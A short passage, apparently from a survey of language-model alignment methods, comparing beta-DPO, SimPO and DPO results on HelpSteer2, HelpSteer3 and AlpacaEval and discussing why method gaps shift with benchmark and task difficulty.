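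In a more dramatic case from Khorasani and colleagues, β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch, won 57.6% of comparisons with DPO after a 1-billion-parameter model was trained on HelpSteer2, a set of human preferences, but only 24.5% on its successor, HelpSteer3. Their 8-billion-parameter SimPO model beat DPO on HelpSteer3 prompts but, without any retraining, scored lower than DPO on AlpacaEval (15.3% against 16.4%). The two tests also used different judges, opponents and treatments of length, so the prompts may not explain the reversal, and the one-point gap on AlpacaEval could easily be noise.

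Gorbatovski and colleagues found that methods perform differently mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty for the model, which may explain why gaps between methods appear in some comparisons and not others. A gap could disappear with a larger model, for which the task is easy, and return on a harder task.
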